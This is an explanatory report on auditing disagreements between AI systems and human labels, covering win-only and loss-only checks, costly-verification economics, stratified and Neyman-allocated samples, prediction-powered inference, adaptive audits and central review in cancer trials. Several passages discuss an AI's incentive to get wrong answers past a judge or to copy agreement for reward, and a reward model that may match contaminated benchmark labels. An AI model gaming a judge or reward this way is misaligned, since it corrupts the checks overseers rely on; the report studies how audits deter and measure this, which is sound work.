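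One of the six reward models, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on questions about which answer is better, while the other five agreed with 38%. The paper suggests that the benchmark questions may have got into the model's training data by accident, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The model's answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Skywork has not released the training data. Because the other five showed no general tendency to side with wrong labels, the result is a reason for caution about this model but only weak evidence about reward models in general.

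In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the company's own account, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a selective check. They started from 40 million pairs of answers, most with labels that no person had verified. In the first stage, they looked for pairs similar to those that their current reward model got wrong, and had language models relabel them using human-labelled examples as a guide. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the reward model had misjudged, but only one for a pair it had judged correctly with 90% confidence. In the second stage, they kept a label without review if the reward model was confident enough in it.

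This is an efficient way to find labels that conflict with the reward model, and one of the resulting models did better than all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. But a wrong label would pass the second stage if the reward model had already learned the same mistake. Such a filter could have contributed to the 78%, although neither paper tests this. Four of the seven benchmarks contain flagged labels. About 5% of questions were flagged, so if the 40-point difference holds for all of them, it would add roughly 2 points to the model's score.

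The screen for suspect labels has a similar gap. Before running it, the researchers removed 1,685 questions on which all the models except the reward models gave the same answer, because such questions can't be used to tell which model is stronger. They separately checked the few where every model contradicted the label, but a wrong label that every model matched would go unnoticed.

Labels of this kind can do more damage than random mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers replaced correct answers in the training data with wrong ones that the model itself had given, so each replaced label had the same error as the model. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A statistical correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, and only rechecking the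 labels helped.

### The economics of costly verification

Economists have studied selective checking since the 1970s, and in their models it is often the best policy. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can verify only at a cost. Suppose a firm owes a lender 100. The lender has no reason to care how much the firm earned if it pays in full, but checks its books if it says it can pay only 60.

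Checking only the low reports is enough because a firm gains nothing by exaggerating its income. The direction matters because if the lender checked only firms that paid in full, every firm would report a low income. Townsend proves that the best contracts of this type verify incomes below some level and require a fixed payment above it. Similarly, real lenders investigate only after a default, and insurers investigate only people who file a claim. Townsend also shows that checking at random can do better than always checking the low reports.

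Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, reach a similar result for a prize that several people want. For example, a foundation might have one grant to award among applicants who know the value of their own projects. The foundation names a favoured applicant and a threshold. If nobody else reports a value above the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the grant without a check. Otherwise, the foundation checks whoever reported the highest value and awards the grant only if the report is true. It never checks the losers, who gain nothing from a false claim. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal procedure is essentially a random choice among procedures of this form.

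The threat of losing the prize may be too weak to deter lying if the check comes only after the award. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a winner who faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many applicants, the best procedure shortlists everyone above a threshold and some below it, then draws the winner at random from that list. The foundation gives up some accuracy in choosing the best project, presumably because applicants with poor projects would otherwise have too much to gain from lying.

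An AI that disagrees with a human resembles the firm that reports a low income, because it makes a claim it could benefit from. The economic argument therefore favours checking the AI's wins rather than its losses. This fits the incentive model, in which win-only audits removed all reward for getting wrong answers past the judge. Win-only audits were still too harsh in that model, because the model does not meet two of the economists' conditions.

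In Townsend's model, every justified claim is checked and succeeds. Under a win-only audit, the judge rejects a fifth of the AI's justified claims before the auditor sees them. Auditing every disagreement would solve this. The second condition is that a firm that makes no claim must pay the lender a fixed amount, more than it would pay after a justified claim. The AI in the incentive model, by contrast, gets full marks for every unaudited agreement, so it never gains by disagreeing.

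A smaller fixed payment for agreement would remove the incentive to copy. Suppose the AI earns 0.5 points whenever it agrees, and the auditor checks every disagreement but no agreements. Disagreeing earns p on average, so the AI should disagree exactly when p is above 0.5. Even one-directional audits can produce the right threshold if the payment for agreement is a/2 = 0.40 for win-only audits and (1 + b)/2 = 0.65 for loss-only audits.

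To set these payments, however, the auditor needs to know an error rate of the judge's that the audit doesn't measure. A win-only audit requires a, which depends on how many right answers the judge rejected, and those are among the unaudited losses. Likewise, a loss-only audit requires b, which depends on how many wrong answers the judge accepted, and those are among the unaudited wins.

The economic models also assume that people know the truth and may lie about it, but an AI can be sincerely wrong. If it is 90% sure of answers that are right only 30% of the time, the prospect of an audit will not deter it from giving them, though repeatedly losing rewards may eventually correct its confidence. Townsend further assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which is in doubt when people oversee an AI more capable than they are.

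### Deterring, repairing and measuring

A spot check can discourage bad answers, correct them, or measure how common they are. A one-directional check can discourage bad answers if it covers the cases where the AI would gain from being wrong, which are AI wins and, if agreement is also rewarded, agreements. Checking only AI losses deters nothing, because the worst outcome for the AI is that its answer stays rejected.

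One-directional checks can also repair errors, and focusing on likely errors is often a good use of a limited budget. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a model on its own majority answers and obtained correct labels for a fifth of the problems. The correct labels prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

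The repaired data will have fewer errors, but those that remain may all favour the same side. In the constructed example from earlier, correcting the AI wins leaves 15 errors, all against the AI, while correcting the AI losses leaves 25, all in its favour. For training, the second outcome is probably worse than the 10 extra errors alone would make it, because an AI can learn to produce more of the kind of answer that was wrongly rewarded. Developers who can re-check only one side should therefore usually choose accepted answers, unless their verifier almost never accepts a wrong one.

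The costs of the two errors can show whether the losses are worth checking, without any measurement. Suppose each check costs 10, acting on a wrong AI answer costs 100, and overlooking a right one costs 5. In the constructed example, checking the 100 wins costs 1,000 and prevents 2,500 in damage. Checking the 50 losses costs 500 and would prevent only 250 even if all those verdicts were wrong. A hospital or company with costs like these can reasonably leave the losses unchecked, provided it doesn't use the results to compare the AI with its staff.

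A one-directional check fails only for measurement, since it gives just a limit on the accuracy gap. The other two purposes sometimes depend on measurement. If overlooking a right AI answer costs 40 instead of 5, checking the losses pays for itself when more than a quarter of them are wrongly decided. The true share in the example is 30%, so spending 500 would prevent 600 in damage. An auditor who has checked only wins can't know this without checking some losses.

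## Sampling designs for an unbiased audit

To measure accuracy, an audit must give every case a known probability above zero of being audited, including cases where the AI and the human agree. The probabilities can differ between cases. The auditor sets them before seeing any verdicts, uses them to select cases at random, and weights each audited case by one divided by its probability. The same weighting corrects for selective biopsies, but here the auditor doesn't have to estimate the probabilities afterwards.

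The auditor can skip a type of case only if its contribution to the estimate is known in advance. Cases where the AI and the human agree don't affect the gap between their accuracies, so an audit of the gap alone can leave them out, but an audit of the AI's accuracy must include them.

### The weighted estimate

The constructed example has 850 agreements with 30 shared errors, 100 AI wins with 25 wrong verdicts, and 50 AI losses with 15 wrong verdicts. Suppose the auditor can afford 120 checks and draws 84 agreements, 23 wins and 13 losses at random. A typical result would be:

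| Kind of case | Cases | Audited | AI right among the audited | Each audited case counts as | Estimated cases where the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 850 | 84 | 81 | 10.1 | 820 |
| AI win | 100 | 23 | 17 | 4.3 | 74 |
| AI loss | 50 | 13 | 4 | 3.8 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 102 | | 909 |

The weighted estimate of accuracy is 90.9%, and the true figure is 91%. Without the weights, the auditor would get 102/120, or 85%, because disagreements make up 30% of the sample but only 15% of the cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an unweighted average of selectively audited cases can settle on a wrong value even if the number of audits grows without limit.

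The same sample also gives an estimate of the accuracy gap. Among the audited wins, the AI leads 17 to 6, and this difference of 11 scales up to 48 cases. Among the audited losses, it trails 9 to 4, and this difference of 5 scales up to 19 cases. The estimated gap is 29 cases, or 2.9 points, compared with a true gap of 3 points.

In general, let N be the total number of cases, N_h the number of kind h, n_h the number of those that the auditor checks, and a_h the share of the checked ones in which the AI is right. Then:

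estimated accuracy = Σ (N_h/N) · a_h

variance = Σ (N_h/N)² · (1 − n_h/N_h) · S_h²/n_h

Statisticians call this a stratified estimator and call the kinds of case strata. S_h is the standard deviation within stratum h, which is about √(a_h(1 − a_h)) for right-or-wrong answers. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The factor (1 − n_h/N_h) falls to zero when the auditor has checked every case in a stratum, because that stratum then adds no sampling error.

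For the accuracy gap, each disagreement counts as +1 if the AI is right and −1 if the human is, and each agreement counts as 0. This doubles S_h for disagreements and makes it zero for agreements. Any disagreements where neither is right also count as 0.

### How to divide 120 checks

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described how to divide a fixed number of checks among strata so that the estimate has the smallest variance. Each stratum receives checks in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, N_h·S_h, so strata that are larger or whose outcomes vary more get more checks.

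| Kind of case | N_h·S_h for the AI's accuracy | Checks | N_h·S_h for the gap | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 850 × 0.185 = 157 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| AI win | 100 × 0.433 = 43 | 23 | 100 × 0.866 = 87 | 78 |
| AI loss | 50 × 0.458 = 23 | 13 | 50 × 0.917 = 46 | 42 |

The best design therefore depends on the question. About 70% of the checks should go to agreements when estimating accuracy, but none should when estimating the gap. Agreements matter for accuracy because, although they are very predictable, they are so numerous that even a small error rate has an effect. The next table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for these two designs and three others.

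| Design | Agreements, wins, losses checked | AI's accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 120 | 102, 12, 6 on average | 2.45 | 3.31 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 102, 12, 6 | 2.07 | 2.95 |
| Best for accuracy | 84, 23, 13 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| Compromise | 60, 38, 22 | 2.06 | 1.33 |
| Best for the gap | 0, 78, 42 | no estimate | 0.54 |

A simple random sample would need about 186 checks to match the best accuracy design and about 835 to match the best gap design. With only 120 checks, its standard error for the gap is larger than the gap itself, so it would often fail to show which side is ahead. The compromise seems the most sensible choice for an auditor who wants both figures, because it estimates accuracy almost as well as the best accuracy design and estimates the gap clearly better. An auditor who cares only about the gap might as well do another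 30 checks and cover all 150 disagreements, which gives the exact answer.

Giving every stratum the same number of checks wastes effort. With 40 checks each, the standard error for accuracy would be 2.49 points, slightly worse than if the auditor had ignored the strata. Choi and colleagues found a larger effect when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, using the model's stated confidence to form the strata. With 200 human labels, equal allocation had a typical error of 4.56 points, proportional allocation 2.46 and Neyman allocation 2.41. A simple random sample of that size would have had an error of about 2.8. None of the designs was noticeably biased, even though the confidence figures were poorly calibrated, because they used confidence only to sort the answers and measured accuracy with random checks.

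### Rare shared errors and the rule of three

Counting shared errors takes the most checking in an audit. With the design that best estimates accuracy, 84 checks will find about three of the 30 shared errors, and the estimated total will have a standard error of 16. An auditor could reasonably report anything from a handful to 60.

If n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It works because if the rate were exactly 3/n, the chance of n clean checks in a row would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is about 5%.

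After 84 clean checks the limit is 3.6%, or 30 of the 850 agreements, so the AI's accuracy could still be 3 points lower than the disagreements alone suggest. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean checks, and lowering it to 0.5% takes 600. The usual formula for the standard error doesn't work here. A sample without errors has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the stratum's error rate were known exactly.

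### Letting a pilot set the second wave

To divide the checks using Neyman's formula, the auditor has to know how often each kind of verdict is wrong, which is what the audit is supposed to find out. Auditors usually solve this in two stages, first checking a small pilot sample from every stratum and then using the results to allocate the remaining checks.

In the constructed example, suppose the pilot covers 20 agreements, 10 wins, and 10 losses. The chance that none of the 20 agreements is a shared error is nearly even. If the auditor relied on that sample alone, the estimated standard deviation for agreements would be zero, and the second wave would check none of them. Farahat avoids this by using the rule of three as a floor, so that a stratum with no observed errors gets an error rate of 3/n instead of zero, which is 15% for 20 agreements. If the pilot's estimates for wins and losses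 are about right, the remaining 80 checks are then split into 66 agreements, nine wins, and five losses. Across both waves, the totals are 86, 19, and 15, close to the best design.

Farahat used this approach to audit a language model's labelling of job postings as remote or not remote. A simple random sample would have been inefficient, since 250 postings would contain only about 18 remote jobs that the model had missed. For the first 350 readings, Farahat instead sampled separately from postings the model had flagged as remote and postings it had not, with salaries hidden from the readers. The readers found 62 misses and eight false alarms. After weighting, there were about 22 misses for every false alarm, and misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the error in the pay gap. The 90% interval for that share was wide, from 58% to 99%, but entirely above half. The pilot therefore supported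 focusing the second wave on unflagged postings.

Farahat's second wave was a little less one-sided because it also had to work for an improved label. The new label counted a posting as remote if it gave its location only as "United States", which raised the share of remote jobs caught from 45% to 72%. With fewer remote jobs missed, misses and false flags mattered about equally, and the 300 new readings covered both flagged and unflagged postings. Most of the readings still seem to have come from the largest unflagged group, about 28,500 postings with no keyword for remote work.

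That group shows why a stratum still needs many checks when the first ones find no errors. Before the second wave, the readers had found no remote jobs in it, but the upper limit on the share of remote jobs that had been missed was 3.3%, or about 940 postings. Each posting they read represented around 300 postings, so a single missed remote job would have changed the results noticeably. After 336 readings without a remote job, the upper limit was below 0.9%, or about 250 postings.

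In simulated audits of the same data, Neyman allocation reduced the variance of the estimated pay gap for remote jobs, compared with a proportional design, by 21% to 42% with the original label and by 6% to 19% with the improved label. A better label leaves fewer errors in unexpected places, so the allocation of the audit sample matters less.

### Combining AI labels with audited cases

An AI can label every case cheaply, and people can label a few of them well. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. It starts from the average of the cheap labels and adds an estimate of how wrong they are:

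estimate = average cheap label + (1/N) · Σ (true label − cheap label)/audit probability

The sum runs over the audited cases only. Any cheap label will do, even the default verdict, so the constructed example can show the steps:

1. Label everything. The default verdict counts the AI as right in all 850 agreements and all 100 wins, or 95% of cases.
2. Audit a random sample with known probabilities, here the same 84 agreements, 23 wins and 13 losses.
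3. Subtract the cheap label from the truth in each audited case. The result is −1 for the three shared errors and the six wrong wins, +1 for the four losses in which the AI was right, and 0 for the other 107 cases.
4. Weight these differences. Three errors at 10.1 each and six at 4.3 take away 56 cases, and four at 3.8 add 15, so the correction is −41 cases.
5. Add the correction to the 950 cases from the first step. This gives 909, or 90.9%.

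The answer is the same as before because the default verdict doesn't vary within a stratum, so it adds no information beyond the strata. A separate AI judge could do better if it recognised which wins or agreements were likely to be wrong. For an auditor who uses a simple random sample of 120 without strata, correcting the estimate with the default verdict reduces the standard error for accuracy from 2.45 points to 2.24.

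The estimate stays unbiased even if the AI's labels are poor, provided the adjudicator is right, but poor labels make the corrections vary a lot and the interval wide. Labelling more cases with the AI can't replace audits, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the audited cases. Farahat calculates that achieving a standard error of 0.03 in the logarithm of pay, or about 3%, would take around 1,500 readings with the improved label and 2,100 to 3,000 with the original one, however many postings the model had labelled. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a similar calculation for planning human reviews, based on how well an AI's ratings predict the human ones.

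### Audits that adapt as they go

Auditors often use what they have just found to decide what to check next, and stop when the answer seems clear. Both habits can invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. The weighting still works if each audit probability depends only on earlier results and what the auditor knows about the case before checking it, and the auditor records the probability at the time. Auditors who stop early need an anytime-valid interval, which covers the true value at every point of the audit with a stated overall confidence.

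Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, apply Neyman's idea case by case. Their program first audits at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It uses these to estimate how predictable the human label is from several AI judges' scores, then audits less predictable cases more often. Every case keeps at least a fixed minimum probability of being audited. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

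That saving is relative to other methods that allow early stopping. An auditor who fixes the number of checks in advance needs at most about 385 random labels for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width. Being able to stop at any moment therefore takes many more labels, so a fixed number is better for an auditor who doesn't need to stop early. It is also unclear how much adaptive sampling helps in the long run. *Who Drifted* (2026) cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for estimating an average with prediction-powered inference, steering audits towards uncertain cases is asymptotically no better than a fixed budget. Gao and colleagues' result is for a finite number of labels, so the two results may be compatible.

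Choosing the best of several models is much cheaper than measuring any of them. Ao and colleagues, who published a first version of their work in January 2026, tested this on 385 questions from bank customers. Two AI models, each with two different prompts, had to identify what the customer wanted. One human label per question was enough to mark all four answers. All four gave the same answer to 338 questions, so only the other 47 could affect the ranking. The goal was to find a system within 1 percentage point of the best:

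| Which questions people labelled | Average number of labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random questions from all 385 | 222 |
| Random questions from the 47 disagreements | 28 |
| Adaptively chosen questions from the 47 | 24 |

Nearly all of the saving came from leaving out the agreements, and the adaptive choice added little. But an auditor who stops after 24 labels knows only which system to pick, not how accurate it is.

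Ao and colleagues also propose a more general procedure for audits in which each check covers only one system's answer. It requires a minimum audit probability, which can't be very small because a case with a 5% chance of being audited counts 20 times when it is audited, and the intervals have to allow for such jumps. In one of their simulations with four systems, the intervals contained the true values in all 1,000 runs, but no run reached a decision within 2,000 rounds.

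### Testing for a failure without measuring it

Some auditors want to know whether the AI does badly on any sizeable group of cases, rather than how well it does on average, and they look wherever they expect trouble. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat this search as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, check by check, that the AI's accuracy in a chosen group is below a required level.

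Suppose the required level is 83% and the auditor bets on 63%. Every wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18, and every right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. If the AI is right 83% of the time, the stake doesn't grow on average. If no group falls below 83%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever they stop. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that some group falls below 83%. In a group where the AI is right only 60% of the time, the stake takes about 20 checks to reach 20.

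Zhou and colleagues tested an automated auditor on a program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and found the failure with fewer checks than auditors that followed a fixed plan.

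The legitimate statistical use of a one-directional audit is to prove that an answer key contains errors. Checking only cases where the key marks an AI wrong can do this, and may take very few checks. As Zhou and colleagues point out, such samples can't give the AI's average accuracy. A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In their simulations, auditors with a poor search strategy often passed systems that did have a failing group. Those passes were misleading about the system, even though they correctly reported that the search had found no such group.

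### Rescuing an audit that has to favour one direction

A hospital may have good reason to check every AI win, because acting on a wrong one could harm a patient. It can still estimate the AI's lead by also checking a random sample of losses. In the constructed example, checking only the 100 wins shows just that the lead is between 0 and 10 points. Adding 10 randomly chosen losses gives an estimate of the lead with a standard error of 1.3 points. With 20 losses, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, not much worse than the 0.54 of the best design with the same 120 checks. If the hospital also checks 60 random agreements, it can estimate the AI's accuracy with a standard error of 2 points.

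Each win had an audit probability of 1 and gets a weight of 1, while each of the 20 losses had a probability of 20/50 and gets a weight of 2.5. If a case could enter the audit by more than one random route, the auditor needs its overall probability of selection, which Farahat gives as one minus the probability of not being selected by any route. A loss with a 10% chance in the first wave and a 20% chance in the second has an overall probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

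An auditor can include complaints and hand-picked cases in the same scheme by treating them as a separate stratum, in which every case has been checked and counts once, and drawing a random sample from the rest. The rib fracture study by Huang and colleagues could have used this design. Its 11 hand-picked CT checks barely narrowed the range of possible gaps. If the team had been able to establish the truth for random samples of 100 of the other 1,346 cases in which only the AI reported a fracture, and 20 of the 148 in which only the radiologist did, the standard error of the estimated gap would have been at most about 0.64 points.

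Auditors should avoid pooling the two parts into one unweighted figure. Crayton compared two audits of the same automatic scorer for unsupported claims, one using deliberately difficult answers and the other balanced across models and prompts. A second AI model agreed with 68% of the scorer's positive labels in the difficult audit and 87% in the balanced one. The difficult audit was useful for finding faults, but its 68% reflected the auditor's choice of answers as much as the scorer itself.

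### Central review in cancer trials

Cancer researchers face a similar problem in clinical trials. They commonly judge a new drug by how long patients live before their tumours grow. The doctors at each hospital read the scans, and the trial uses their reading by default. In an open-label trial, these doctors know who is taking the new drug, which could influence their judgement. A central panel that doesn't know who got which treatment can reread the scans, but rereading all of them is slow and costly. The organisers of an academic trial in stomach and oesophageal cancer considered immediate central review unfeasible, according to *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes*.

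Slides from the US National Academies describe two methods, both published in 2011, in which the central panel reviews only a subset of patients. Lori Dodd and colleagues estimate the drug's effect by the panel's standard and ask whether it is still statistically significant and large enough to matter. Much like prediction-powered inference, their estimator combines local readings for every patient with central readings for the subset. Amit and colleagues compare how often the local and central readings differ in each treatment group. A large difference between the groups' disagreement rates suggests that the local doctors favoured one group.

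Dodd, Korn and colleagues (2013), in *An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error*, later applied the first approach to five randomised cancer trials. Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, in *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology*, discuss a two-stage version in which the panel reads all patients' scans only if bias in the sample exceeds a preset threshold.

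There is good evidence on how often such an audit would find a problem. *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) compared hazard ratios based on local doctors' readings with those based on central reviewers' readings, in 49 trials with over 32,000 patients. A hazard ratio measures how fast patients on the new drug get worse or die relative to the comparison group, so a lower ratio favours the drug. The central ratios were on average 4.4% higher than the local ones, so the local doctors saw slightly more benefit. The difference was 6.2% in open-label trials and 1.4% in trials where doctors didn't know the treatment. In 40 of 46 formal tests, both readings led to the same conclusion.

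Lian and colleagues, who all worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, conclude that local readings are reliable enough in some settings. The average looks reassuring, but most of the exceptions went in the same direction. In five of the six tests with different conclusions, only the local reading showed a significant benefit. The central ratio was more than 15% higher than the local one in 17 of 55 comparisons, and at least 15% lower in three. A company can use a random sample of its next trial's scans to find out whether that trial has a gap like those 17, which it can't learn from an average over past trials.

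The sample has to include patients whose doctors reported no tumour growth, or the audit will miss any growth they overlooked. Even a central review of every patient can miss later growth, because once a local doctor reports growth, the patient often changes treatment and the trial's scans may stop. If the scans stop and the review panel disagrees with the doctor, it can't tell when the tumour did grow. No sampling of the existing scans can fix this, because the doctor's report determined which scans were taken.

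### A reporting checklist

Crayton and Farahat both list details that readers need in order to judge an audit. Together with the designs above, they suggest that a report should give:

- the rule that settles unaudited cases, and the full numbers of agreements, AI wins and AI losses;
- the quantity that the audit estimates (accuracy, accuracy gap or something else), the population it applies to, and the versions of the AI and the grader;
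- the audit probability for each kind of case, when the auditor fixed it, and how many cases of each kind they checked, with hand-picked cases listed separately;
- the adjudicator's verdicts for each kind of case, including those in which neither side was right or the adjudicator couldn't decide;
- who the adjudicators were, what they could see, how often they agreed with each other, and how they did on cases with known answers;
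- the weighted estimate and its confidence interval, next to the original unaudited figure;
- the 3/n limit for any kind of case in which the checks found no errors, and the full range of possible results if the auditor left out a kind that matters;
- whether the auditor fixed the number of checks in advance and, if not, the rule for stopping.
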